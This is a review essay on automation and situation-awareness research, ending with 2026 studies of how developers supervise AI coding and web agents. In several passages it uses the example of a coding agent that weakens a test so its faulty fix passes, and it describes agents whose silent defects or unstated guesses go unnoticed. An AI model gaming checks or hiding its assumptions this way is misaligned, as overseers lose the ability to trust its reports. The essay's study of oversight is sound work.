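Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, have been the most persistent critics of the lumberjack effect. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. Three of those four measured SA and found no effect of automation on it. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect either. These results are a fair reason for caution, but one experiment cannot settle whether professionals are immune to the effect.

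The fourth of these experiments supports the lumberjack effect more than its entry in their table suggests. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested how airline pilots in a flight simulator dealt with ice on the aircraft. One aid told the pilots where the ice was, and another also told them what to do about it. The table lists only the benefit in routine conditions. But as Manzey and colleagues recount, when the aids were wrong the pilots did worse than with no aid, and the drop was larger with the aid that recommended an action. Many pilots followed the advice even though they could feel the aircraft behaving in a way that contradicted it.

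Jamieson and Skraaning also describe their own experiments in nuclear power plant simulators in a set of slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In a 1998 experiment, plant experts had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from the simulator's records, they could justify almost any ranking, depending on how they counted the activity of the automatic devices. If so, "more automation" may be harder to define in a power plant, where dozens of devices switch on and off by themselves, than in a laboratory task. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while the operators dealt with system failures. The researchers searched the data for moments when crews were out of the loop and found 17 probable cases, but concluded that the expected decline in performance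 was absent. However, every crew worked with high automation, so the experiment had no low-automation condition for comparison.

Their main evidence is a 2002 experiment, which they reanalysed in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire plant. A computerised system helped them follow their operating procedures at one of four degrees of automation, starting with none. Each session began with a test of the reactor's pressure-relief valves, and one valve stuck open. The computerised system could not continue because the conditions for its next step had not been met. Ideally the crew would close a second valve to block the leak. Another disturbance followed, then an automatic reactor shutdown, and the stuck valve caused trouble again each time.

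More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the fault or change their workload, and their situation awareness scores went up. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues made five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). The most important is that the procedure system kept working when the valve failed. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself stops working or makes mistakes, such as suggesting a wrong step or failing to report a critical fault. An aid that keeps working while something else breaks could well help the crew deal with the problem.

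They also rejected the measure of SA. After each scenario, the operators had rated how important various plant readings were, and the researchers had compared these ratings with those of experts. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Their other objections were that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, that the experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure, and that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down the operators' own opinions. The operators had reported more difficulty working with the system, and more out-of-the-loop problems, as automation increased.

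Jamieson and Skraaning answered the sample size objection well. They added two more scenarios from the same series of experiments, which gave the analysis much more statistical power, and still found no effect on response time or task performance. They were less convincing about SA. They argued that the stuck valve was a recurring problem that operators had to keep thinking about, so ratings made afterwards would reflect real understanding. That may be true, but a rating of importance does not show what the operator believed about the valve at the time. On the operators' opinions, they replied that people may dislike unfamiliar automation without performing worse with it. The opinions and the performance data can both be right, because operators may feel out of the loop and compensate by working harder or checking more.

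The experiment is good evidence that experienced crews can use a more automated aid without getting worse at handling plant faults. It does not show how they would have coped if the aid had sent them to the wrong valve.

### What counts as an automation failure?

The objection about the valve led to a wider argument in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), where Skraaning and Jamieson contend that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. The narrow definition covers only automation that suddenly stops for no apparent reason, as it did for Kaber and Endsley's students, while the broad one covers any unexpected behaviour. They proposed three main types of failure. In an elementary failure, part of the automation breaks. In a systemic failure, the parts interact badly or the automation acts on false information. In an interaction breakdown, the automation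 works as designed but its design misleads the operator, for instance by hiding which mode it is in.

A Turkish Airlines crash near Amsterdam in 2009 shows why the systemic type matters. A faulty altimeter indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground while it was still descending towards the runway. The automatic throttle reduced the engines to idle, as it was designed to do just before touchdown, and the crew noticed the loss of speed too late. On a narrow definition the throttle did not fail, but the pilots would have considered it a failure.

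Fifteen commentaries on the article followed. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed a different classification based on the kind of reasoning involved, and argued that the important distinction for operators is between losing the automation's support and getting wrong behaviour from it. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), thought that human-factors specialists should focus less on types of failure and more on whether the display shows the crew what the automation is doing, including when it "performs as designed" and the result is still dangerous. Endsley renewed the criticisms of the nuclear experiment and added that its operators had no competing task. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the crews had to handle several developing problems at once. But those problems all concerned the same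 plant, so the crews were never in the position of a developer who is designing a feature while her agents work on something else.

The commentators did not agree on a definition, but none of them defended the failures that experimenters usually stage. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed experiments on automated driving and found only two that used a systemic failure. Most experiments also include several failures per session. People often miss a reliable system's first failure and do better on later ones because they have learned to expect them. An experiment that averages results across ten failures could therefore make people look more alert than they would be at work, where failures may be months apart.

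The definition of failure matters a great deal for someone supervising a coding agent. An agent that crashes has failed in the narrow sense, and its row turns red. The agent that weakened a test so that its faulty fix would pass did not stop, and nothing on the screen indicated a problem. The experiments on breakdowns have little relevance to a silent defect like this one, because a breakdown is obvious and participants only have to cope with it. The closest match is the research on aids that give wrong advice.

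In that research, people often accept bad advice. Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments with the life-support simulator in which the aid eventually made a false diagnosis. In one, 21% of participants acted on it, and in the other, 75% did. Most of them had not checked the readings that would have exposed the mistake, while a smaller number had looked at the right readings and followed the aid anyway. People who had never seen the aid fail in training checked less. In their own experiments, Manzey and colleagues found that some people discounted the contradictory evidence and others seemed to look at it without taking it in.

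It is less clear that this problem grows with automation. In the icing experiment, the more automated aid misled pilots more, and Rovira and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern in military command decisions. But in the 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people were about equally complacent and uncritical with all three aids, and even an aid that only diagnosed the fault was enough to stop them checking.

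### Awareness with the automation held constant

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) shows how much conditions other than the amount of automation can matter, because the experiment did not vary that amount. In it, 18 people monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. After about ten seconds, a tone sounded and up to three other vehicles converged on the one being monitored. The participant then reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order. Participants sometimes watched four camera views on large monitors, sometimes had only a vest that vibrated in the direction of each hazard, and sometimes had both.

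After every trial, participants rated their own awareness with SART. With the cameras alone, the average score was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone, and workload was higher for the drone. Both vehicles were autonomous, but hazards could approach the car from eight positions on one level and the drone from fourteen positions at three heights. The vest raised awareness scores for both vehicles without a measurable increase in workload.

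Nothing failed in this experiment and nobody had to take over, so it is only indirect evidence about the conundrum. The tone also told participants when to pay attention, so they didn't have to notice this for themselves. Oddly, people who wore the vest with the screens switched off rated their awareness higher than people who could see the vehicles coming. They may have known more, since a buzz on the shoulder is easier to interpret than four moving pictures, or the task may just have felt easier. The answers about number, position and order could have helped to decide between these explanations, but Wang and colleagues analysed only the ratings. Still, their results suggest that the complexity of the situation and the form of the display can change how aware people feel, even when the degree of automation stays the same.

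### How far the prediction holds

The best-supported part of the lumberjack effect is that more automation usually improves routine work and often, though less reliably, reduces workload. For example, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some earlier studies found similar workload in partly automated and manual driving.

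There is reasonably good evidence that people with a few hours' training take over less well on a simulated control task when automation has been carrying out actions for them and then stops completely. Whether this holds for professionals is an open question. In the nuclear experiment, which is often cited as a refutation, the automation never gave a wrong instruction, and pilots who received wrong instructions did show the effect. Expertise probably helps with faults that people have trained for, but there is little reason to assume that it protects them from a confident but mistaken recommendation.

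Lower awareness is the least dependable part of the prediction. It appeared in fewer than half of the experiments that tested for it, and automation can raise awareness instead when it relieves people of an overwhelming task. A developer who hands one tedious job to an agent may end up better informed about her project, but she may not if she uses the time to start five more agents. We can't tell from these experiments at what point added automation would cancel the benefit, because none of them let people fill the time they saved with more automation.

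If more automation does make takeover harder, one remedy is to use less of it. Slides from a 2021 talk published by the National Academies suggest that machines should support diagnosis and leave decisions to people, and add that this reduces the benefits of automation as well as the harm from its failures. Few developers would accept that, since agents are meant to act. The slides also suggest transparency, which means showing people what the automation is doing as it works. An ambient soundscape would be one way to do this. This suggestion assumes that poor takeover results from lost awareness, so the value of transparency depends on whether the people who know less about the automation are the ones who miss its failures.

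## Can awareness scores tell who will miss a failure, and when?

If people miss failures because they have lost awareness, supervisors with low awareness scores should miss more of them. Researchers have seldom tested this directly. They usually give people an SA test during a simulated task and correlate the scores with how well they did the task overall. Several reviews have pooled these correlations and found a positive link, but they differ on its strength. Much of the difference comes from one statistical choice.

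### How closely scores follow performance

*The validity of situation awareness for performance* (Bakdash et al., 2021) combines 678 correlations between situation awareness and performance from 77 papers. The papers used ten different measures of situation awareness. The average correlation was 0.26.

A correlation (r) is 1 when two scores rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no linear trend. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other. Since 0.26² is 0.068, SA scores account for about 7% of the variation in performance. The other 93% reflects everything else, including skill, speed, luck and measurement error.

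Individual correlations vary widely around the average, plausibly from −0.15 to 0.60, depending on the task and the measures. An SA score is quite informative at the top of that range, but at the bottom, people with better scores perform slightly worse. Bakdash and the other reviewers concluded that training or displays that improve SA may not meaningfully improve performance.

Endsley had reached a much more favourable verdict in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021). She reviewed 243 studies of SAGAT, in which operators answer questions while the simulation is frozen, and SPAM, in which they answer while it runs, and judged both to be good predictors of performance. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, give the figures: objective measures of situation awareness predicted performance in 89% of studies,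 with an average correlation of 0.46.

The table shows what these correlations would mean for someone trying to pick good supervisors. The percentages in the last column are calculated by assuming that both scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. With no correlation, they would be 50%.

| Correlation | Source | Variation accounted for | Chance that a person in the top half for awareness is also in the top half for performance |
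|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | Bottom of the plausible range | 2% | 45% |
| 0.26 | Average of 678 correlations | 7% | 58% |
| 0.46 | Average in Endsley's review | 21% | 65% |
| 0.60 | Top of the plausible range | 36% | 70% |

If a company let only the more aware half of its developers supervise agents, about one in three of those chosen would be below-average performers, even by Endsley's figure.

### Leaving out the weak results

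*Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) explains how Endsley's review arrived at an average correlation of 0.46. Only 46 of the papers in the review addressed whether SA predicts performance. Endsley gave a paper the full score for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations was positive and statistically significant, however many others were not. She gave half a point for a result that just missed significance, and zero only if every result fell short. She then averaged only the significant and nearly significant correlations.

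Bakdash and colleagues could reanalyse 38 of the 46 papers, which reported 241 correlations in detail. Of these, 124 were not statistically significant. Including all 241 lowered the average correlation from 0.46 to 0.29.

The filter raises the average because most of these studies were small. The typical one had 24 participants, and at that size a correlation must reach about 0.34 to count as significant in the test Endsley used, or about 0.27 to count as nearly significant. The filter therefore excludes a study that by chance finds 0.20 but keeps one that finds 0.45. If the true correlation were 0.29 in every study of this size, the results that passed the filter would average a little over 0.4.

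The 89% has a similar explanation. A study of 24 people has a 41% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.29. But the typical paper reported three correlations, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is

1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79

So a modest link is enough to make most papers look predictive. The 89% is still evidence of a link, because if SA and performance were unrelated, only about 14% of papers with three correlations would produce a significant positive one by chance.

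Both averages leave out 139 correlations that Bakdash and colleagues counted in 14 of the papers. The researchers had clearly tested these correlations but either did not report them or described them only as not significant. The missing correlations were probably weaker than the published ones, so even 0.29 may be too high.

Endsley and Sasangohar reasonably reply that the critics ignored which aspects of SA should logically relate to which aspects of performance. A pilot's knowledge of her fuel level should not help her answer the radio, and including such pairs in an average will understate the correlation between measures that should be related. Researchers can avoid this by deciding which pairs belong together before looking at the results. Endsley's review instead treated a correlation as relevant if it was significant, so the evidence could hardly have counted against the theory. An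 average correlation of 0.26 to 0.29 is therefore more believable than 0.46, although well-matched pairs may correlate more strongly.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer meta-analysis of 265 effect sizes from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, found a "moderately" positive association between SA and performance. This may not contradict the Army researchers' findings. A correlation of about 0.3 is conventionally called medium, and the Army researchers used that word for 0.29. They called an average of 0.26 weak because SA theory treats awareness as critical to performance, and a critical factor would be expected to account for more than 7% of the variation.

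### Other reasons the figures vary

The Army review covered ten measures of all kinds, including poor ones such as self-ratings, while Endsley considered only objective tests. This difference can't explain much of the review's lower average, because Endsley's own papers gave almost the same figure once the weak results were included again.

The choice of performance measure probably matters more. In sport, SAGAT scores have predicted results poorly, presumably because a player who reads the game well can still be slow. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, strongly endorses the concept but insists on separating awareness from choice and action. The more a task depends on strength, speed or judgement, the less well an awareness score can predict the outcome. Awareness and performance may also have a curved relationship, which an ordinary correlation can understate. *Team situation awareness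 accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues, 2021) found such a curve between the accuracy of fighter teams' awareness and their performance.

Unreliable tests also pull correlations towards zero. If a test is so noisy that the same person would score quite differently on another set of questions, her score can't predict anything very well. The usual formula is

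observed r = true r × √(reliability of the SA score × reliability of the performance score)

where a reliability of 1 means no random error. Researchers seldom report reliability for SAGAT. Among nursing students, estimates of its internal consistency, one kind of reliability, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. With a reliability of 0.5 for the SA test and a perfect measure of performance, a true correlation of 0.37 would appear as 0.26. Awareness may therefore matter more than the scores suggest. But this is little comfort to anyone who wants to use the scores, since the noise is still in them.

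### Comparing displays and comparing people

Endsley's defence of SAGAT rests on sensitivity as well as prediction. A measure is sensitive if it detects differences that should exist in theory, such as those between experts and novices or between a good display and a poor one. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended, with proper freezes and enough participants. The figure for SPAM was 64%. Bakdash and colleagues object that one significant difference was again enough to count a study as a success, so these percentages are probably too high as well.

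A sensitive measure of awareness does not necessarily predict performance. Endsley found SPAM and SAGAT equally predictive of performance even though SAGAT was much more sensitive. For example, if twenty developers supervised agents with an ordinary list on the screen and twenty others also had a soundscape, SAGAT might show that the second group knew more on average about what their agents were doing. Within each group, though, the developers who missed a weakened test might have scored about the same as those who caught it.

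The result would be good evidence that the soundscape informs people, but weak evidence that it helps them catch failures. An experiment on monitoring by ear therefore has to measure what people know and count the failures they catch.

Most of these correlations also compare different people. *Using Situation Awareness and Workload to Predict Performance in Submarine Track Management* (2018) points out that SA is supposed to be a state that changes within a person, so a drop in someone's awareness should predict a drop in her own later performance. This can be true even if comparisons between people show little. A veteran developer may always know less than an anxious beginner about what her agents are doing and still catch more of their mistakes. But she may do worse than usual on days when she pays them no attention. The comparison between people matters for choosing a supervisor, but deciding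 when she needs help depends on changes in her own awareness.

### Is lost awareness a cause or a label?

Some critics doubt that SA can explain failures at all. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, accepted the term as a description of something worth studying, but argued that treating it as a cause gives a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" that gets in the way of research. The reasoning is circular if the only evidence that the developer lost awareness is that she missed the weakened test.

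Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made a broader criticism of terms like complacency, their main example. They argued that these terms replace one label with another instead of breaking a problem into measurable parts. As a result, they said, no observation can prove the terms wrong, and people apply them to situations they were never meant for.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered in 2008 that SA is distinct from performance and that researchers can check it against the true state of the world. A developer's answer to a SAGAT question is right or wrong whether or not she later catches the error, so the reasoning is not circular. Endsley and Sasangohar say this reply "thoroughly debunked" the criticism.

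The defence answers the criticism for experiments that use an objective test. The modest correlations between awareness scores and performance support the defence, since a test that only measured performance would correlate almost perfectly with performance. But the criticism still applies to many accident reports, where nobody tested the operator's awareness beforehand and the investigator infers from the crash that the operator had lost it. It would also apply to a company that explained a faulty release by saying that the developer had lost awareness of her agents.

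Flach's warning about causes also still applies. Awareness scores may correlate with performance because awareness helps people perform, but a well-rested or more skilful person could also score higher on both. To show that awareness is the cause, an experimenter would have to change it while holding skill, workload and options constant, and then see whether people catch more failures. Better displays usually change several of these at once.

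### Awareness spread across people and tools

Other critics accept the concept but disagree about where awareness resides. In their account, called distributed situation awareness (SA), it belongs to the whole system of people and tools, and no single person needs to hold all of it. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) applies this idea to accidents and argues that systems, rather than people, lose SA. The article responds to Sidney Dekker, who had worried that talk of "losing SA" puts the blame for a failure of the whole system on one person.

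The developer with the payment bug works in such a system, which also includes the agent, the list of coloured rows, the automated tests and the record of changes. The record contained the weakened test from the moment the agent edited it. On the distributed view, the question is why that information did not reach whoever accepted the work. Perhaps the row shows only whether tests pass, and nobody arranged for changes to tests to appear separately. This diagnosis is more useful than "she wasn't paying attention" because the company can act on it.

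In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley replied that displays and reports provide information but are not aware of anything. If awareness could reside in them, she argued, a system would count as aware whenever the necessary facts were stored somewhere in it. Her point fits the weakened test, since the edit was in the record throughout but protected no customers. Supporters of the distributed view can answer that they care about how information flows, not just whether it is present.

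*State-of-Science*, a comparison of individual, team and system models, concludes that no one approach suits every problem. Scoring individuals is the natural way to find out whether a developer has learned something from a sound. But the score can mislead when she sensibly relies on her tools to store facts instead of memorizing them, because she may then do badly on SAGAT and still do her job well. That may be one reason the correlations are so low.

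### How long before attention slips

Endsley's model does not specify when supervisors will lose track of automation. Research on vigilance, complacency and mind wandering offers some timings, but each concerns a different kind of lapse.

The classic work on vigilance is by Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who wanted to know why wartime radar operators missed targets. In experiments he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps for two hours and reported the rare double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and the figure rose only slightly after that. In later experiments, much of the decline in detection came in the first 15 minutes, or in the first five when the signals were hard to see.

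The best-known experiment on complacency is by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Participants flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any fault that the automation missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was catching far fewer of the automation's failures than the other group. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the failures whether or not the reliability varied. The experiment suggests that complacency depends on having something else to do, as a developer normally does while her agents run.

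Researchers usually study mind wandering by interrupting people at intervals and asking what they were thinking about. In 2024, Zanesco, Denkova and Jha combined data from many such experiments and found that mind wandering becomes more frequent the longer a task lasts. People drift away and come back repeatedly rather than starting to drift at a particular minute, so the average trend gives little idea of whether someone's mind will be wandering at a given moment.

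None of these timings applies directly to a developer with agents in the background. Mackworth's participants were trying to watch, while the developer is busy with other work. The 20 minutes in the complacency experiment came from a session with fairly frequent failures, and she may go days without seeing one. Mind wandering means drifting away from the current task, but a developer absorbed in her own design is concentrating on something other than the agents.

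Endsley's account of goals fits her case better, since her picture of the agents starts to go out of date when she turns to her design. How quickly it goes out of date depends more on the agents than on her. What she knew an hour ago is still true if an agent has been waiting for permission since then, but her picture is wrong within two minutes if the agent edits ten files in that time. Predicting when she will lose track therefore requires information about the agents' activity, which Endsley's model does not include.

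All of these timings are also group averages. In the second half hour of Mackworth's test, people still caught about three quarters of the signals, and he could not predict from the decline which ones a particular person would miss.

### Estimating awareness as it changes

Another approach is to detect a lapse as it happens instead of forecasting it. SAGAT can't do this in ordinary work because someone has to stop the task and ask questions, so researchers have looked for signs of a lapse that a machine could measure continuously.

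Overloaded people have less attention to spare, but workload would be a poor stand-in for a developer's SA unless someone had checked how the two are related in her case. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, tested the connection with people controlling unmanned vehicles on a simulated inspection task for a space station. As workload rose, SA fell by about 20% on average, but the pattern varied greatly between people. The researchers measured workload by asking participants and by giving them a secondary task. For half the participants, SA was correlated with only one of the two measures, and for another 30% it was correlated with neither.

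Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, fitted 31 people with sensors for brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica Endsley.) In a set of simplified piloting tasks from NASA, the participants watched dials, answered radio calls, moved fuel between tanks and took over steering when the autopilot failed. At twelve unpredictable moments in 24 minutes, the simulation froze and they answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of SA. They might have to say whether a pump was on (perception), whether the fuel in a tank was rising or falling (comprehension), or whether the tank would drop below its limit in the next 30 seconds (projection).

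The researchers then tried to predict each score from the sensor readings, and tested the predictions on data they had not used to build the model. They reported accuracy as

Q² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)

Q² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. The overall SA score had a Q² of 0.36, which means that its typical error was about 20% smaller than the error from guessing the average. Q² was 0.26 for projection, 0.14 for perception and 0.00 for comprehension.

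That last figure is discouraging for anyone hoping to detect when a supervisor has seen a change but misunderstood it. Comprehension was also the level that suffered in Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment. The questions may be part of the problem. Each level had only six yes-or-no items, so a person who guessed every answer would get five or six right about one time in nine, and sensors can't predict lucky guesses. Smith and colleagues also found that brain activity and eye movements contributed most to predicting projection and the overall score, and that a smaller set of sensors could do about as well as the full set.

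Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, used the same family of piloting tasks to compare people who did the work with people who monitored automation doing it. SA scores were about half as high in the monitoring condition, which supports the idea that passive monitoring lowers awareness, even if the scores are poor at ranking individuals. An index of mental engagement, calculated from electrical activity in the brain (EEG), was related to SA even after the researchers controlled for workload, difficulty and performance. Blood oxygen in the brain, measured using light, did not correlate with SA.

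EEG could also tell active work from monitoring with 76% accuracy, but software can already detect whether a developer is writing code herself or has handed the job to an agent. It is harder to tell an informed supervisor from an uninformed one when both are sitting quietly.

A warning system would need to be more than 76% accurate, because dangerous lapses may take up only a small part of the day. Suppose a developer's awareness is dangerously low for ten minutes out of every hundred, and a detector classifies each minute correctly 76% of the time. It would flag about eight of the ten bad minutes and about 22 of the ninety good ones, so nearly three out of four warnings would be false.

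## Where do people lose track of AI agents?

Research on people who supervise AI agents is new, and most of the results date from 2026. Most of the evidence about what people do while agents run comes from interviews and surveys. The experiments mostly concern how people check finished work. In these, researchers counted the mistakes that people missed but did not measure situation awareness (SA) with an objective test such as SAGAT.

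### While the agents run

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they rarely followed an agent's run as it happened. Most never chose to read the agent's reasoning. The developers put a lot of work into reviewing the results afterwards and into controlling the agent beforehand, by writing standing instructions, agreeing a plan with it and splitting large jobs into small ones. When they did notice trouble during a run, it was often through an indirect clue, such as the run taking unusually long.

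Dhanorkar and her co-authors suspect that this is because the jobs were small. If an agent finishes in a few minutes, a glance or a final review seems to be enough. Some developers also found it inefficient to correct an agent mid-run. One said that new instructions didn't get the agent back on track, so the only option was to stop it and start again, which makes watching less worthwhile. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company, and the interviews took place in the summer of 2025. Agents now handle much longer tasks, for which a glance is less likely to be enough.

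Running several agents at once adds other problems. The 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed typically ran three. They missed agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer, lost track of which session was working on which feature, and struggled to resume work after an interruption. They could not have solved these problems by reading everything the agents wrote. Long and colleagues cite estimates that a coding agent writes 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, three agents writing continuously would produce at least ten times as much code as one person could read.

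A better display helped with some of this. Long and colleagues had 16 developers do short coding tasks with and without their dashboard. With it, the developers completed 63% more tickets in a given time and reported that keeping track took less effort. They also rated their own SA higher, although self-ratings are a poor guide to what people know. But they did not feel significantly more in control, or think their interventions redirected the agents any better. The dashboard showed them which agent needed attention, but they still had to judge whether its code was right.

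People also differ in how much they supervise. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) sorted users of a web-browsing agent into four groups by when and how they stepped in, including one that intervened often and one that hardly ever did. In the survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 69% of software practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, while 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose both answers, and many people probably do both, depending on the task.

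### Silent defects in finished code

The most detailed experiment on supervising agents is by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate, to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, contained a silent defect on another and failed visibly on the third. The order varied between participants.

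Participants had to pass a set of automated checks before handing in each solution. The researchers told them beforehand that these covered only basic functionality. Code with a silent defect still passed the checks, while a visible failure came with a comment that exposed the problem. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, accounting for refunds and cancellations. Its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

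Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done. One participant said that learning of a failure suggested "a trap in the questions" and led to more thorough checking. The first-round figure is probably closer to ordinary work, where people seldom get such prompt feedback. The success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the refund task, so both averages depend on which defects were chosen, and neither is an estimate of how many real defects people miss.

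More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Few participants simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did some checking beyond what the experiment required. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in the 43 tasks in which the defect survived:

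| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

So in two thirds of the failures, the participant never tested anything specific. Asking the agent to check its own code is a weak test, because an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may well misunderstand it again. Participants were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round than in the first, but their recognition of the defect improved reliably, from 31% of tasks to 54%.

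**Confidence.** In 34 of the 43 failed tasks, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.12 on tasks where a defect survived and 4.30 on tasks where they had fixed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

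**The effect of a visible failure.** Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A failure may make people more careful, and a single success may make them relax again. However, the difference only just reached statistical significance, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. The 11 cases came from six people, and two more fixes would have raised the rate from 9% to 27%.

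Participants fixed about four in ten silent defects, whether the defects came before or after the visible failure. This comparison isn't a good test either, because half of the "before" tasks were in the second round, and participants had already seen a visible failure in the first.

**Gaze and heart rate.** Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. None of these measures reliably showed that someone was about to miss a defect. Across all the silent-defect tasks, participants' eyes came to rest less often when they fixed the defect (147 times a minute) than when they missed it (167). But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, the pattern reversed. The heart and breathing measures did not distinguish successes from failures.

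Simpler measures did better. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they recognised it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra time probably went on fixing the defect, so a long review may partly result from noticing a problem. Software that warned people about short reviews would also flag many quick reviews of correct code.

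### Wrong answers from a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and records its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to collect a set of recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got to the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Only two participants realised this, one because the agent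 raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

Other participants noticed a problem and carried on. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another noticed that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and thought that was good enough.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation linked to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the explanation and 65% with the list. The three summaries came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable, but an agent can misread a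 page even when its steps are sensible.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new display around the list and linked each item to the record of the run. In the third study, each participant judged four finished answers with this display and four with the original, and half the answers were wrong. The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

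| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The new display seems to have made people faster at finding errors and more confident when they missed them, with no meaningful effect on accuracy. These results are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants, and the confidence interval for the gain in speed includes zero.

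The small gain in accuracy came from people rejecting fewer right answers, not from catching more errors. Based on the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display led to two more correct judgements out of 48, because two people had rejected right answers with the original display and nobody did with the new one.

### Shortcuts in reviewing

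The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed described four shortcuts for reviewing an agent's work:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the summary or the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when it worked in an area they did not know well.

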